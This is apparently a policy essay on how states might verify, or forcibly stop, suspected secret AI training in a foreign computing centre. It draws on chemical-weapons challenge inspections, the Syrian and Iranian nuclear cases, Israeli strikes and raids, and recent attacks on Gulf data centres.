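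The draft does not seem to have become law. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* predicted a final text in early 2026. In June 2026, Across Africa News' blog post *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) still described the draft as under review. A month later, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) did not include the hub law in its list of the main AI policies that Saudi regulators had issued since March.

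A Saudi hub could hold AI chips rather than the records kept in Estonia's room. Computer Weekly reported that analysts had expected the law to help Saudi Arabia get chips that American export controls would otherwise have blocked. The United States then dropped those controls, and Nvidia announced a sale to a state-owned Saudi fund as the first step in a plan for several hundred thousand chips drawing 500 megawatts. These chips are for Saudi Arabia's own use, but a country that can power five weather centres could also host one for a foreign government.

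### Protected from whom?

Suppose State A moved its servers into a data embassy in State C. Its agreement with State C would protect the servers only from State C. The agreement would not bind State B, which had not signed it, but State B would still violate State C's sovereignty if it entered to search the servers without State C's consent.

State B would lose the help of State C's courts. If the servers stood in an ordinary commercial data centre, State B could ask State C's justice ministry for a search warrant, as governments do in fraud cases. State C might well agree, since it would not be investigating itself. But once State C has promised not to search the room, its judges cannot authorise a search without breaking that promise. If the servers were in a virtual hub governed by State A's law, State B would have to persuade State A's own courts to authorise the search.

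State A could end the protection at any time by consenting to a visit. State C could end it by withdrawing from the agreement as its terms allow. Even before then, State C would have leverage because it would control the electricity and cables. The company that sold the chips could demand audits as a condition of sale. The Security Council could also override the agreement.

An AI treaty could remove most of the problem with wording similar to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections in a member's territory "or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that member. State B could then demand access from both State A and State C, if both had joined, and neither could cite the data embassy as a reason to refuse. Members would also have to promise not to sign hosting agreements that kept inspectors out.

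### Russia and Syria's chemical weapons

Russia's support for Syria is a well-documented example of what a patron state can prevent, but Russia first helped to get inspectors in. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and Western governments threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons, and Syria became a member on 14 October. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls this "coercive compliance". Trapp had advised the convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces it. Within about a year, the OPCW and the UN had eliminated Syria's declared stockpile.

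The declaration was incomplete, and in 2014 Syria admitted to further facilities. New reports of chemical attacks also appeared that year. Over the next decade, an OPCW team raised 26 problems with the declaration and resolved seven. A second team investigated the reported attacks. Both teams worked with Syria's consent and without terms of reference negotiated by the OPCW's members. As Trapp points out, they therefore depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left them open to accusations of bias.

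In 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia supported the investigation until it began to blame Syria's armed forces. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. That autumn Russia vetoed several attempts to extend the investigation, which then closed.

Russia had no veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify attackers. In its first report, in April 2020, the new team blamed Syria for attacks on the town of Ltamenah. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. Outside the OPCW, France began a partnership in 2018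 to collect evidence and publish the names of people under sanctions, and 41 states had joined it by August 2019.

Russia's vetoes therefore did much more to prevent punishment than discovery. This distinction would matter less in the weather-centre case, because most of the evidence of a secret training run is inside the building. Investigators could identify a chemical attack from victims, witnesses and samples without entering the factory that made the weapon.

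### Douma and Barzah

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, outside Damascus. OPCW investigators set out on 12 April but did not reach the site until 21 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) attributes the delay to explosives, other security risks and a hostile crowd that confronted a scouting party. Western governments accused Syria and Russia of stalling, and Russia blamed UN security procedures. The investigators eventually concluded that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it reacts with materials such as wood and leaves compounds that last much longer.

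The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites on 14 April without waiting for that conclusion, firing 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre alone. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017. Samples from the later visit, in November, contained none of the chemicals on the treaty's control lists, and the inspectors saw no forbidden activity.

Those results were weak evidence of innocence. The OPCW had told Syria on 19 January 2017 that it would visit ten days later. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. They did not see every area, although the OPCW's Executive Council had required unrestricted access. Greengarden suggests that Syria could have moved cylinders of chlorine during the delay. Scientists there said the centre developed medicines. When inspectors returned in November 2018, after the bombing,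 they detected a controlled chemical in a sample, and the Assad government never gave the OPCW a satisfactory explanation.

Greengarden, then a law student, asks why three governments with enough information to aim 76 missiles at Barzah did not use it to request a challenge inspection. They may have wanted to punish the attack on Douma, which an inspection would not have done. But the bombing of Barzah gave other suspected states a reason to doubt that admitting inspectors would protect them. Before opening the weather centre, State A would want to know how much protection a clean report would give it.

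### After Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. The new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW. In March 2025 inspectors visited several sites, including some that Assad had never declared. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 suspected sites might need checking, compared with the 27 Assad's government had acknowledged. Not all of the suspected sites will have held weapons.

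Inspectors got this access more than eleven years after Syria joined the treaty. They got it because the Syrian government fell, not because Russia changed its position or the Security Council acted.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to demand a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to powerful patrons but give no examples. Four disputes offer a rough test of that explanation.

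| Accused | Main accuser | Did a great power protect the accused? | What the accuser did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, around 2000 | United States | Not to the extent that Russia protected Syria | Repeated the accusation |
| American base at Guantánamo Bay | Cuba | The accused was a great power | Accused the United States publicly |
| Syria, 2013–2024 | United States, Britain and France | Yes, Russia | Supported investigations that needed Syria's consent, and bombed sites |
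| Russia, after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury | Britain | The accused was a great power | Ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to identify the poison |

Three of the four fit the claim. But if patrons were the main reason, accusers should have challenged some suspects without one, and they have never challenged anyone. The voting rule also gives a patron little power, since blocking an inspection takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. Greengarden counted 12 members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the 2018 air strikes. Without those 12, Russia could have won at most 29 votes.

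OPCW members also never used an even stronger right to request inspections in Syria. In September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council decided that any member state could name a suspected Syrian site, and the organisation would inspect it as soon as possible unless its director-general judged the inspection unwarranted. The council could not stop an inspection. Russia, a member of the council, had helped negotiate the plan behind this decision.

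Accusers have other reasons not to request an inspection, even when the suspect has no allies. They must explain their suspicion, which may expose a spy or a tapped phone line. The accused may demand an inspection in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, it can claim to have been cleared. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also cites politics, intelligence sources and fear of retaliation as influences on whether a state would request one. Greengarden replies that several states could make a joint request, so that none would be an obvious target for retaliation, and that accusers could rely on public evidence. In Syria that evidence included thousands of videos, but State B might have only satellite pictures and an informant.

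Disuse also makes the first request harder. Trapp thinks members feared that a failed challenge inspection in Syria would damage the procedure itself. Members also disagree about whether an accuser must exhaust all other consultations before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The European Union points out that the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the relevant clause, so consultation is only encouraged.

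Inspections also face practical obstacles. In 2002 Tucker brought together 28 experts from eight countries to work through a hypothetical challenge inspection of a chemical complex of about 700 acres. The scenario assumed a team of 30 inspectors, but the two airlines serving the country each had only ten free seats per day. Trial inspections had used teams of about ten.

British officials learned from their own trials that "no building is so sensitive" that a host cannot offer some form of access. This weakens State A's excuse for refusing all access, though the trials took place at British government sites, not in computing centres. The officials also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

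The evidence suggests that patrons are one reason states don't use challenge inspections, but not the main one. A patron may matter most after an inspection, because an accuser that expects a veto gains little from proving its case. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for AI might still help, because no state would have to reveal an informant or invite retaliation to start an inspection. But it would not settle what to do if the inspection found a violation.

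### Bases, airspace and votes

A state that gives up on inspection and plans a raid needs help from other countries too, unless the target is in a neighbouring country. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers based in Britain cross their airspace to attack Libya. The detour around Spain and Portugal added more than a thousand miles each way and required repeated refuelling in the air. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory.

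Helicopters carrying troops have a much shorter range than bombers, so a raid on the weather centre would probably need a base or a ship nearby. Any country whose airspace the raiders crossed without permission would have its own complaint. A country that gave permission would share the legal risk, because under a definition the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. State A's neighbours would therefore have good reason to refuse permission, even if they shared State B's suspicion.

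A patron can protect a site by having its own people there. In April 2018 American planners chose targets in Syria partly to reduce the risk of hitting Russian forces. If State A's ally sent fifty engineers to help run the weather centre, any attack by State B would risk killing them.

A raiding state can also benefit from powerful allies. State B would want a permanent member of the Security Council to veto any resolution condemning the raid, and allies to keep trading with it afterwards. The veto therefore protects lawbreakers on either side of a dispute, as long as a permanent member supports them.

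### Three versions of State A

State B's options would depend much more on State A's alliances than on the strength of the evidence. The second row of the table assumes that both states have joined an AI treaty with the same voting rule as the chemical weapons treaty.

| What State B might try | State A has no protector | A permanent member protects State A | State A is a permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
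| Security Council order to open the site | Possible with nine votes and no veto | The protector can veto it | State A can veto it |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 council members object | Same rule, but the protector may support a refusal | Same rule, but nobody could force State A to comply |
| Cutting off chips and trade | Likely to hurt | The protector may replace what State A loses | State A may retaliate |
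| Raid | Unlawful but perhaps feasible | Unlawful, with a risk of war with the protector | Unlawful, with a risk of nuclear war |

Without allies, State A would have the same legal protection as any other state, but it could not stop the Security Council from overriding that protection. State B would still have to persuade the Council that secret AI training threatened the peace. Governments with large computing centres of their own might hesitate to set that precedent.

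If a great power protects State A, State B should negotiate with the protector as well as with State A. Russia helped bring Syria into the chemical weapons treaty when it feared an American attack on its ally. Russia and China also voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2010, although both countries had often looked to them for support. A patron might itself want to know what was in the weather centre, because a client with very powerful AI might no longer need its protection or take its advice. State B could invite the patron's experts to join the inspection. This would fail if the patron was a partner in the project or was renting the computers itself.

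Forcing a permanent member of the Security Council to open a site would be too risky, so it will admit inspectors only if it gets something in return. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at their missile factories in the 1980s because each wanted to see the other's. If State B is small, it has no computing centres that a great power wants to inspect, so its best chance may be for a rival great power to negotiate access and share what the inspectors find.

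## What strikes and raids achieved, and what access they cost

If State A has no protector, State B could probably attack the weather centre and survive the diplomatic consequences. It would still have to judge whether an attack would end the suspected project or only lead State A to hide it better. Defenders of strikes cite the reactors that Israel destroyed in Iraq and Syria, neither of which ever operated. Critics cite the secret programme that Iraq built after the first attack, and Iran, where inspectors have not seen the most dangerous uranium since June 2025.

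### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a French-built research reactor open to IAEA inspectors. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen bombs on it in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. In resolution 487, the Security Council condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system, since a government has less reason to admit inspectors if another country may bomb the site anyway. The Council also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the agency, but Israel paid no compensation and kept its Dimona site closed.

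Israel's defenders doubted that inspections were worth protecting. Roger Richter, an American inspector who resigned after the attack, told a Senate committee that inspections could not have stopped Iraq from secretly making plutonium.

The inspectors kept their access to Iraq's declared sites, but Iraq moved its weapons work to places they did not see. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the bombing and the budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza exaggerated on other subjects, so those figures are doubtful, but the shift to secret enrichment is well documented.

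Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 and found that Saddam had wanted a bomb since the late 1970s. He wanted it to neutralise Israel's nuclear threat so that Arab armies could fight Israel in a long conventional war. Both accounts can be right, because Saddam already had the ambition and the attack gave him a reason to spend far more on it and to hide the work.

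Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, but this was partly because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to a war that ended its nuclear programme. Israel could not have planned on that war. Bombing alone would not have ended the programme. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that American planners began the 1991 air campaign with two nuclear targets on their list, and that UN inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites.

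### Syria's reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in Syria's Deir al-Zor province. President George W. Bush had declined Israel's request that the United States bomb it. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and so had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA what it knew until the following April, so inspectors could not demand a visit while the building stood.

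Syria removed the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008, and their samples contained processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's bombs, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused both a second visit and access to three other suspected sites. Assad's government said the site had been a conventional military base, according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

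Proof came only after Assad fell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 29 August 2026 inspectors saw excavated cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The agency also confirmed that a connected site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The board closed the case in September, according to another Al-Monitor report (2026).

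The strike therefore left the fuel behind, and inspectors took nineteen years to confirm what Israel had hit. But it worked, because the reactor was the one part of its program that Syria, which had depended on North Korean help, could not easily replace. Natural uranium is no use for a bomb without a reactor or an enrichment plant, and nobody has reported a second Syrian reactor. Israeli officials point out that Islamic State overran much of the province in 2014.

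### The archive in Tehran, 2018

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open the safes with torches and left before the guards arrived in the morning. Prime Minister Netanyahu later said they had taken 55,000 pages and 183 discs of records on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iran called the documents fake.

The IAEA compared Israel's documents with its own records and satellite images, then asked to visit places where it could take samples. In the inquiry that followed, it found uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin. Iran kept inspectors out of another site, Marivan, until August 2020, and the samples they took there also contained uranium. Without the samples, the board would have had only Israel's documents to weigh against Iran's denial.

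The agency paused its investigation of Iran's secret work in 2015 and has run a major new one since 2019, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The board censured Iran by 20 votes to 2 in June 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, and found it in non-compliance a year later. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, according to another article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A burglary thus contributed to a formal finding of non-compliance more than seven years later. The inquiry mostly concerned work that had ended in the early 2000s. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the agency found clear violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

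Inspectors visited Turquzabad a year after the raid, so the raid did not itself end their access. Its indirect effect on access is harder to measure. Eight days after Netanyahu presented the documents, President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal and cited them in his speech, though he had long wanted to leave. In February 2021, after the killing of a scientist whom Netanyahu had named in that presentation, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors also could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops.

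### The missile plant near Masyaf, 2024

On 8 September 2024 about 120 Israeli soldiers landed by helicopter near Masyaf, in western Syria, entered an underground missile plant and blew it up from inside. According to the Israeli military's account, published the following January, they took documents, left within three hours and suffered no casualties. Syrian state media reported that the accompanying air strikes killed 18 people.

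Iran built the plant underground in response to bombing. Israel says that Iran started planning it in late 2017, after Israeli aircraft destroyed an above-ground rocket-engine factory. The replacement was deep inside a mountain, and Israel eventually sent troops because it was not confident that bombs would reach the machinery. Assad fell three months after the raid, so nobody knows whether Iran and Syria would have built another underground plant.

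Unlike a missile strike, a raid also lets soldiers see what is inside a building before deciding whether to destroy it. If raiders at the weather centre found racks of ordinary processors, they could leave without destroying a forecasting service. They would still have entered illegally, and some of them or State A's guards might already have died in the fighting.

All of these operations depended on detailed knowledge and on a weakness in the defences.

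| Operation | What the attacker had to know | Weakness it used |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | The reactor's layout, and how soon it would hold radioactive fuel | Iraq's air defences mainly faced Iran, its enemy in a war |
| Deir al-Zor, 2007 | What was inside, which photographs taken there revealed | Syria had left the building almost undefended to avoid drawing attention |
| Tehran archive, 2018 | The alarms, the guards' hours and which safes mattered | Nobody guarded the warehouse at night |
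| Masyaf, 2024 | The plan of the tunnels, which the troops rehearsed for two months | Years of civil war had weakened Syria, and the plant was near the coast |
| Iran, June 2025 | The position of several underground halls | Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences |

Israel carried out all five operations, and the United States joined the last. Israel has a very capable intelligence service that had watched the target governments for decades, so these cases are a poor guide to whether a State B with only satellite images and a suspicion would succeed.

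### What the bombing of Iran destroyed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in non-compliance. Iran told the agency the same day that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the campaign ended two days later.

The June 2025 strikes severely damaged Iran's centrifuge plants. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that the agency had counted more than 20,000 centrifuges at three plants before the war. A research group cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) estimated that the attacks disabled nearly 22,000 and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

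The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium when the war began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said that the 60 per cent material could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. Rauf, who once worked on verification policy at the agency, calculates that this material could fit in as few as sixteen cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. As the attacks began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later.

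In March 2026 Grossi said a significant share of this uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). By November he was saying the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

The agency also does not know where the new enrichment plant is. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and Iran says the plant was attacked. No inspector has ever seen it, so it could be wrecked, empty or working. The Institute for Science and International Security also names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild.

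### Who caused the gap in Iran?

Iran blames the attackers. Its ambassador, Najafi, told the board in September that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material was, as a direct result of an unlawful war.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran for the inspectors' absence from the bombed sites. In their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, delivered by Farrey (2026), they accepted that safety concerns had affected the inspectors' work. But they pointed out that the agency saw no current technical or safety reason to stay away and was ready to return at short notice. The board had waited more than a year before reporting Iran, and they think Iran wasted that time.

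The sequence of visits supports part of each account. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in August 2025. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for all the sites, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed a critical resolution. Even so, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except one unfinished power station that held no nuclear material. The war had not made inspection impossible throughout the country, but inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

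Iran also seems to have had access to sites it would not let inspectors see. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and work at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors could still need a long time to search the ruins because of the risk, raised by Rauf, of unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds.

Iran's fear of another attack was justified. Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran on 26 February, and technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. But on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, and the inspectors stopped all their work. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad. Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted on keeping the key sites closed until a final deal, according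 to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Najafi says American attacks resumed three weeks after the signing.

The attacks interrupted inspections, and Iran has restricted them since. Inspectors lost access to the damaged sites after the first war and to almost everything else after the second. Since February they have visited only Bushehr, in June and September. The agency's guidelines call for a check of highly enriched uranium every month, so it has missed about seventeen checks in a row.

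At the November board meeting the four Western governments again called the missing uranium a concern for every member, as Murphy reported, and Iran again refused to accept the blame. The Security Council had discussed the case in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its leader had not authorised talks. He also said Iran would rebuild the damaged installations with its own expertise.

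Supporters of the bombing can answer, probably correctly, that Iran is much worse placed to make a bomb than it was in June 2025, whatever inspectors can see. Uranium at 60 per cent needs more enrichment, and Iran has lost the plants known to be capable of it. But supporters cannot confirm this, because inspectors lost track of centrifuge production four years before the war and do not know how many spare machines Iran had made. Inspectors have also never found the one plant that might hold some.

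### The Amazon data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the attacks the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. No public information shows whether the sites were supporting any armed forces. UNIDIR describes such buildings as hard to hide and extremely costly to protect, because their owners designed them to withstand hackers and floods, not weapons.

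So State B could probably hit the weather centre, but it is less certain what that would stop. Cloud companies spread their customers' work across many buildings and borders, and UNIDIR warns that a country trying to cut off an enemy's computing might end up attacking neutral states. If State A rented machines in State C, State B would have to decide whether to attack a neutral state.

Under the laws of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage". UNIDIR says that lawyers must assess this advantage without counting backups elsewhere. But those backups may determine whether an attack is worthwhile for State B, which is not at war and would first need a valid claim of self-defence.

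### What would survive at the weather centre

A successful strike would destroy most of the 70,000 chips. Replacing all 70,000 would cost about $2.2 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, and State A might be unable to buy that many. Large electrical transformers can also take years to replace. A country under export controls might never recover from the loss.

The model is much easier to save. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send a one-terabyte copy of an unfinished 70-billion-parameter model out of the building in 80 seconds. If State A did this every hour, a strike would destroy at most an hour of progress. The table assumes that State A has 7,000 spare H100s elsewhere, a tenth of the original number, and that they run just as efficiently.

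| When the strike lands | Computing still to do | Time needed on the spare chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before a 90-day run starts | All of it | 900 days |
| On day 60 | One third | 300 days |
| After the run ends | None | None |

An early strike could therefore delay the project by more than two years, if State A found no other chips. A strike after the model was finished would cause no delay, because the model could run on a single server with eight H100s, and one ten times larger would need only about three such servers. State B therefore has the best chance of stopping the project early, when there is little evidence that it exists.

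A strike might also kill the engineers. In June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. Civilians keep their legal protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR treats how this rule applies to data-centre staff as an open question. Killing the engineers would not reliably end the project, because their methods would survive in code and with colleagues who were elsewhere.

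Unlike an AI model, uranium cannot be copied. Iran may have moved its 440.9 kilograms, but inspectors who found every cylinder would have found all of it. Finding one copy of a model would prove that State A had trained it, but not that no other copies existed. Israel could also stop Syria by destroying the only reactor that could use its fuel, whereas State A could continue on any large enough group of suitable chips. An attack on the weather centre would be more like the one on Deir al-Zor if State A had no other chips and no way to get them, and State B would need to establish that first.

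State A could respond to the attack by dividing its remaining chips among smaller buildings, putting them underground or moving the work into ordinary commercial data centres with many civilian customers. Like Iran, it would have a strong excuse to refuse inspectors. If the building had really been a weather centre, the attack might make State A want an AI programme for the first time. State B, like the United States after al-Shifa, might never be able to show that it had chosen the right target.

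### If the host has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites and asked how the United States would react. It held back partly because China had a small nuclear arsenal, and partly because of American opposition and the size of the Chinese army. North Korea had no proven bomb in 1994, when the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, but its artillery could reach Seoul.

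Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Dimona in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither attack brought a nuclear reply. But both took place during wars already under way, and neither threatened something the victim regarded as the key to its future security. A government that believed advanced AI would decide the balance of power might regard its main computing site as the key to its future security.

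If the building handled military data as well as AI training, State A might also mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it. State B could reduce this danger by announcing that its aim was limited, but State A might not believe it.

A strike is harder to justify if copies of the model exist elsewhere. In the earlier example, a strike that removed 40 per cent of the danger could justify a risk of nuclear war of up to 2 per cent. If State A had already sent copies elsewhere and the strike would remove only 5 per cent of the danger, the acceptable risk would fall to 0.25 per cent. Copies also weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a threat to destroy a project deters less once the project can survive the attack.

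### What evidence would settle the dispute

The danger is the chance that the host pursues a forbidden project, multiplied by the chance that nobody notices in time and the chance that the project succeeds if nobody interferes. Both sides agree that a good strike lowers the last of these, but critics believe that it raises the first two.

Suppose that before a strike *r* is 20 per cent, *u* is 10 per cent and *c* is 80 per cent, so the danger, their product, is 1.6 per cent. The strike cuts *c* to 20 per cent. If the angry host is now 50 per cent likely to try (*r*) and, with the inspectors gone, 60 per cent likely to escape notice (*u*), the danger rises to 6 per cent. If *r* stays the same and *u* only doubles, the danger falls to 0.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why proof of heavy damage, which is what governments usually publish after a strike, is not enough to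 establish whether the strike reduced the danger.

Iran could supply evidence on all three. Rauf notes that the agency has an accurate count of tagged uranium cylinders from just before the war. If inspectors found them all under the rubble at Isfahan, the critics' case about hidden material would be much weaker. If some were missing, and inspectors traced them to a new plant with centrifuges made after 2021, the critics would be largely right. The state of the Isfahan plant that Iran did not declare until June would also help. Iranian records might show whether leaders ordered any move towards a bomb before or after the bombing. Captured Iraqi records partly answered that question for Osirak, though historians had to wait thirty years.

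Researchers also need to study programmes that nobody attacked. The United States did not strike Yongbyon in 1994, and North Korea tested a bomb twelve years later. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after negotiations, though the Iraq war may also have influenced its decision. Because attackers choose targets they expect to destroy, a fair comparison would match attacked and spared programmes by how advanced they were and how weakly they were defended. There are too few cases to do this well.

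A company could test the effect of losing a data centre in a way that nuclear history does not allow. It could switch off a whole data centre in the middle of a large training run, without warning the team, and measure how long the team took to resume with only the copies and chips it had elsewhere. Amazon's records of how quickly its Gulf customers recovered would also help, although most of those customers were probably not training large models. If teams routinely resumed within days, State B would gain little from bombing one building. If they needed a year to find enough chips, a strike could cause a substantial delay, and State B would need a plan for using that year to get inspectors in.
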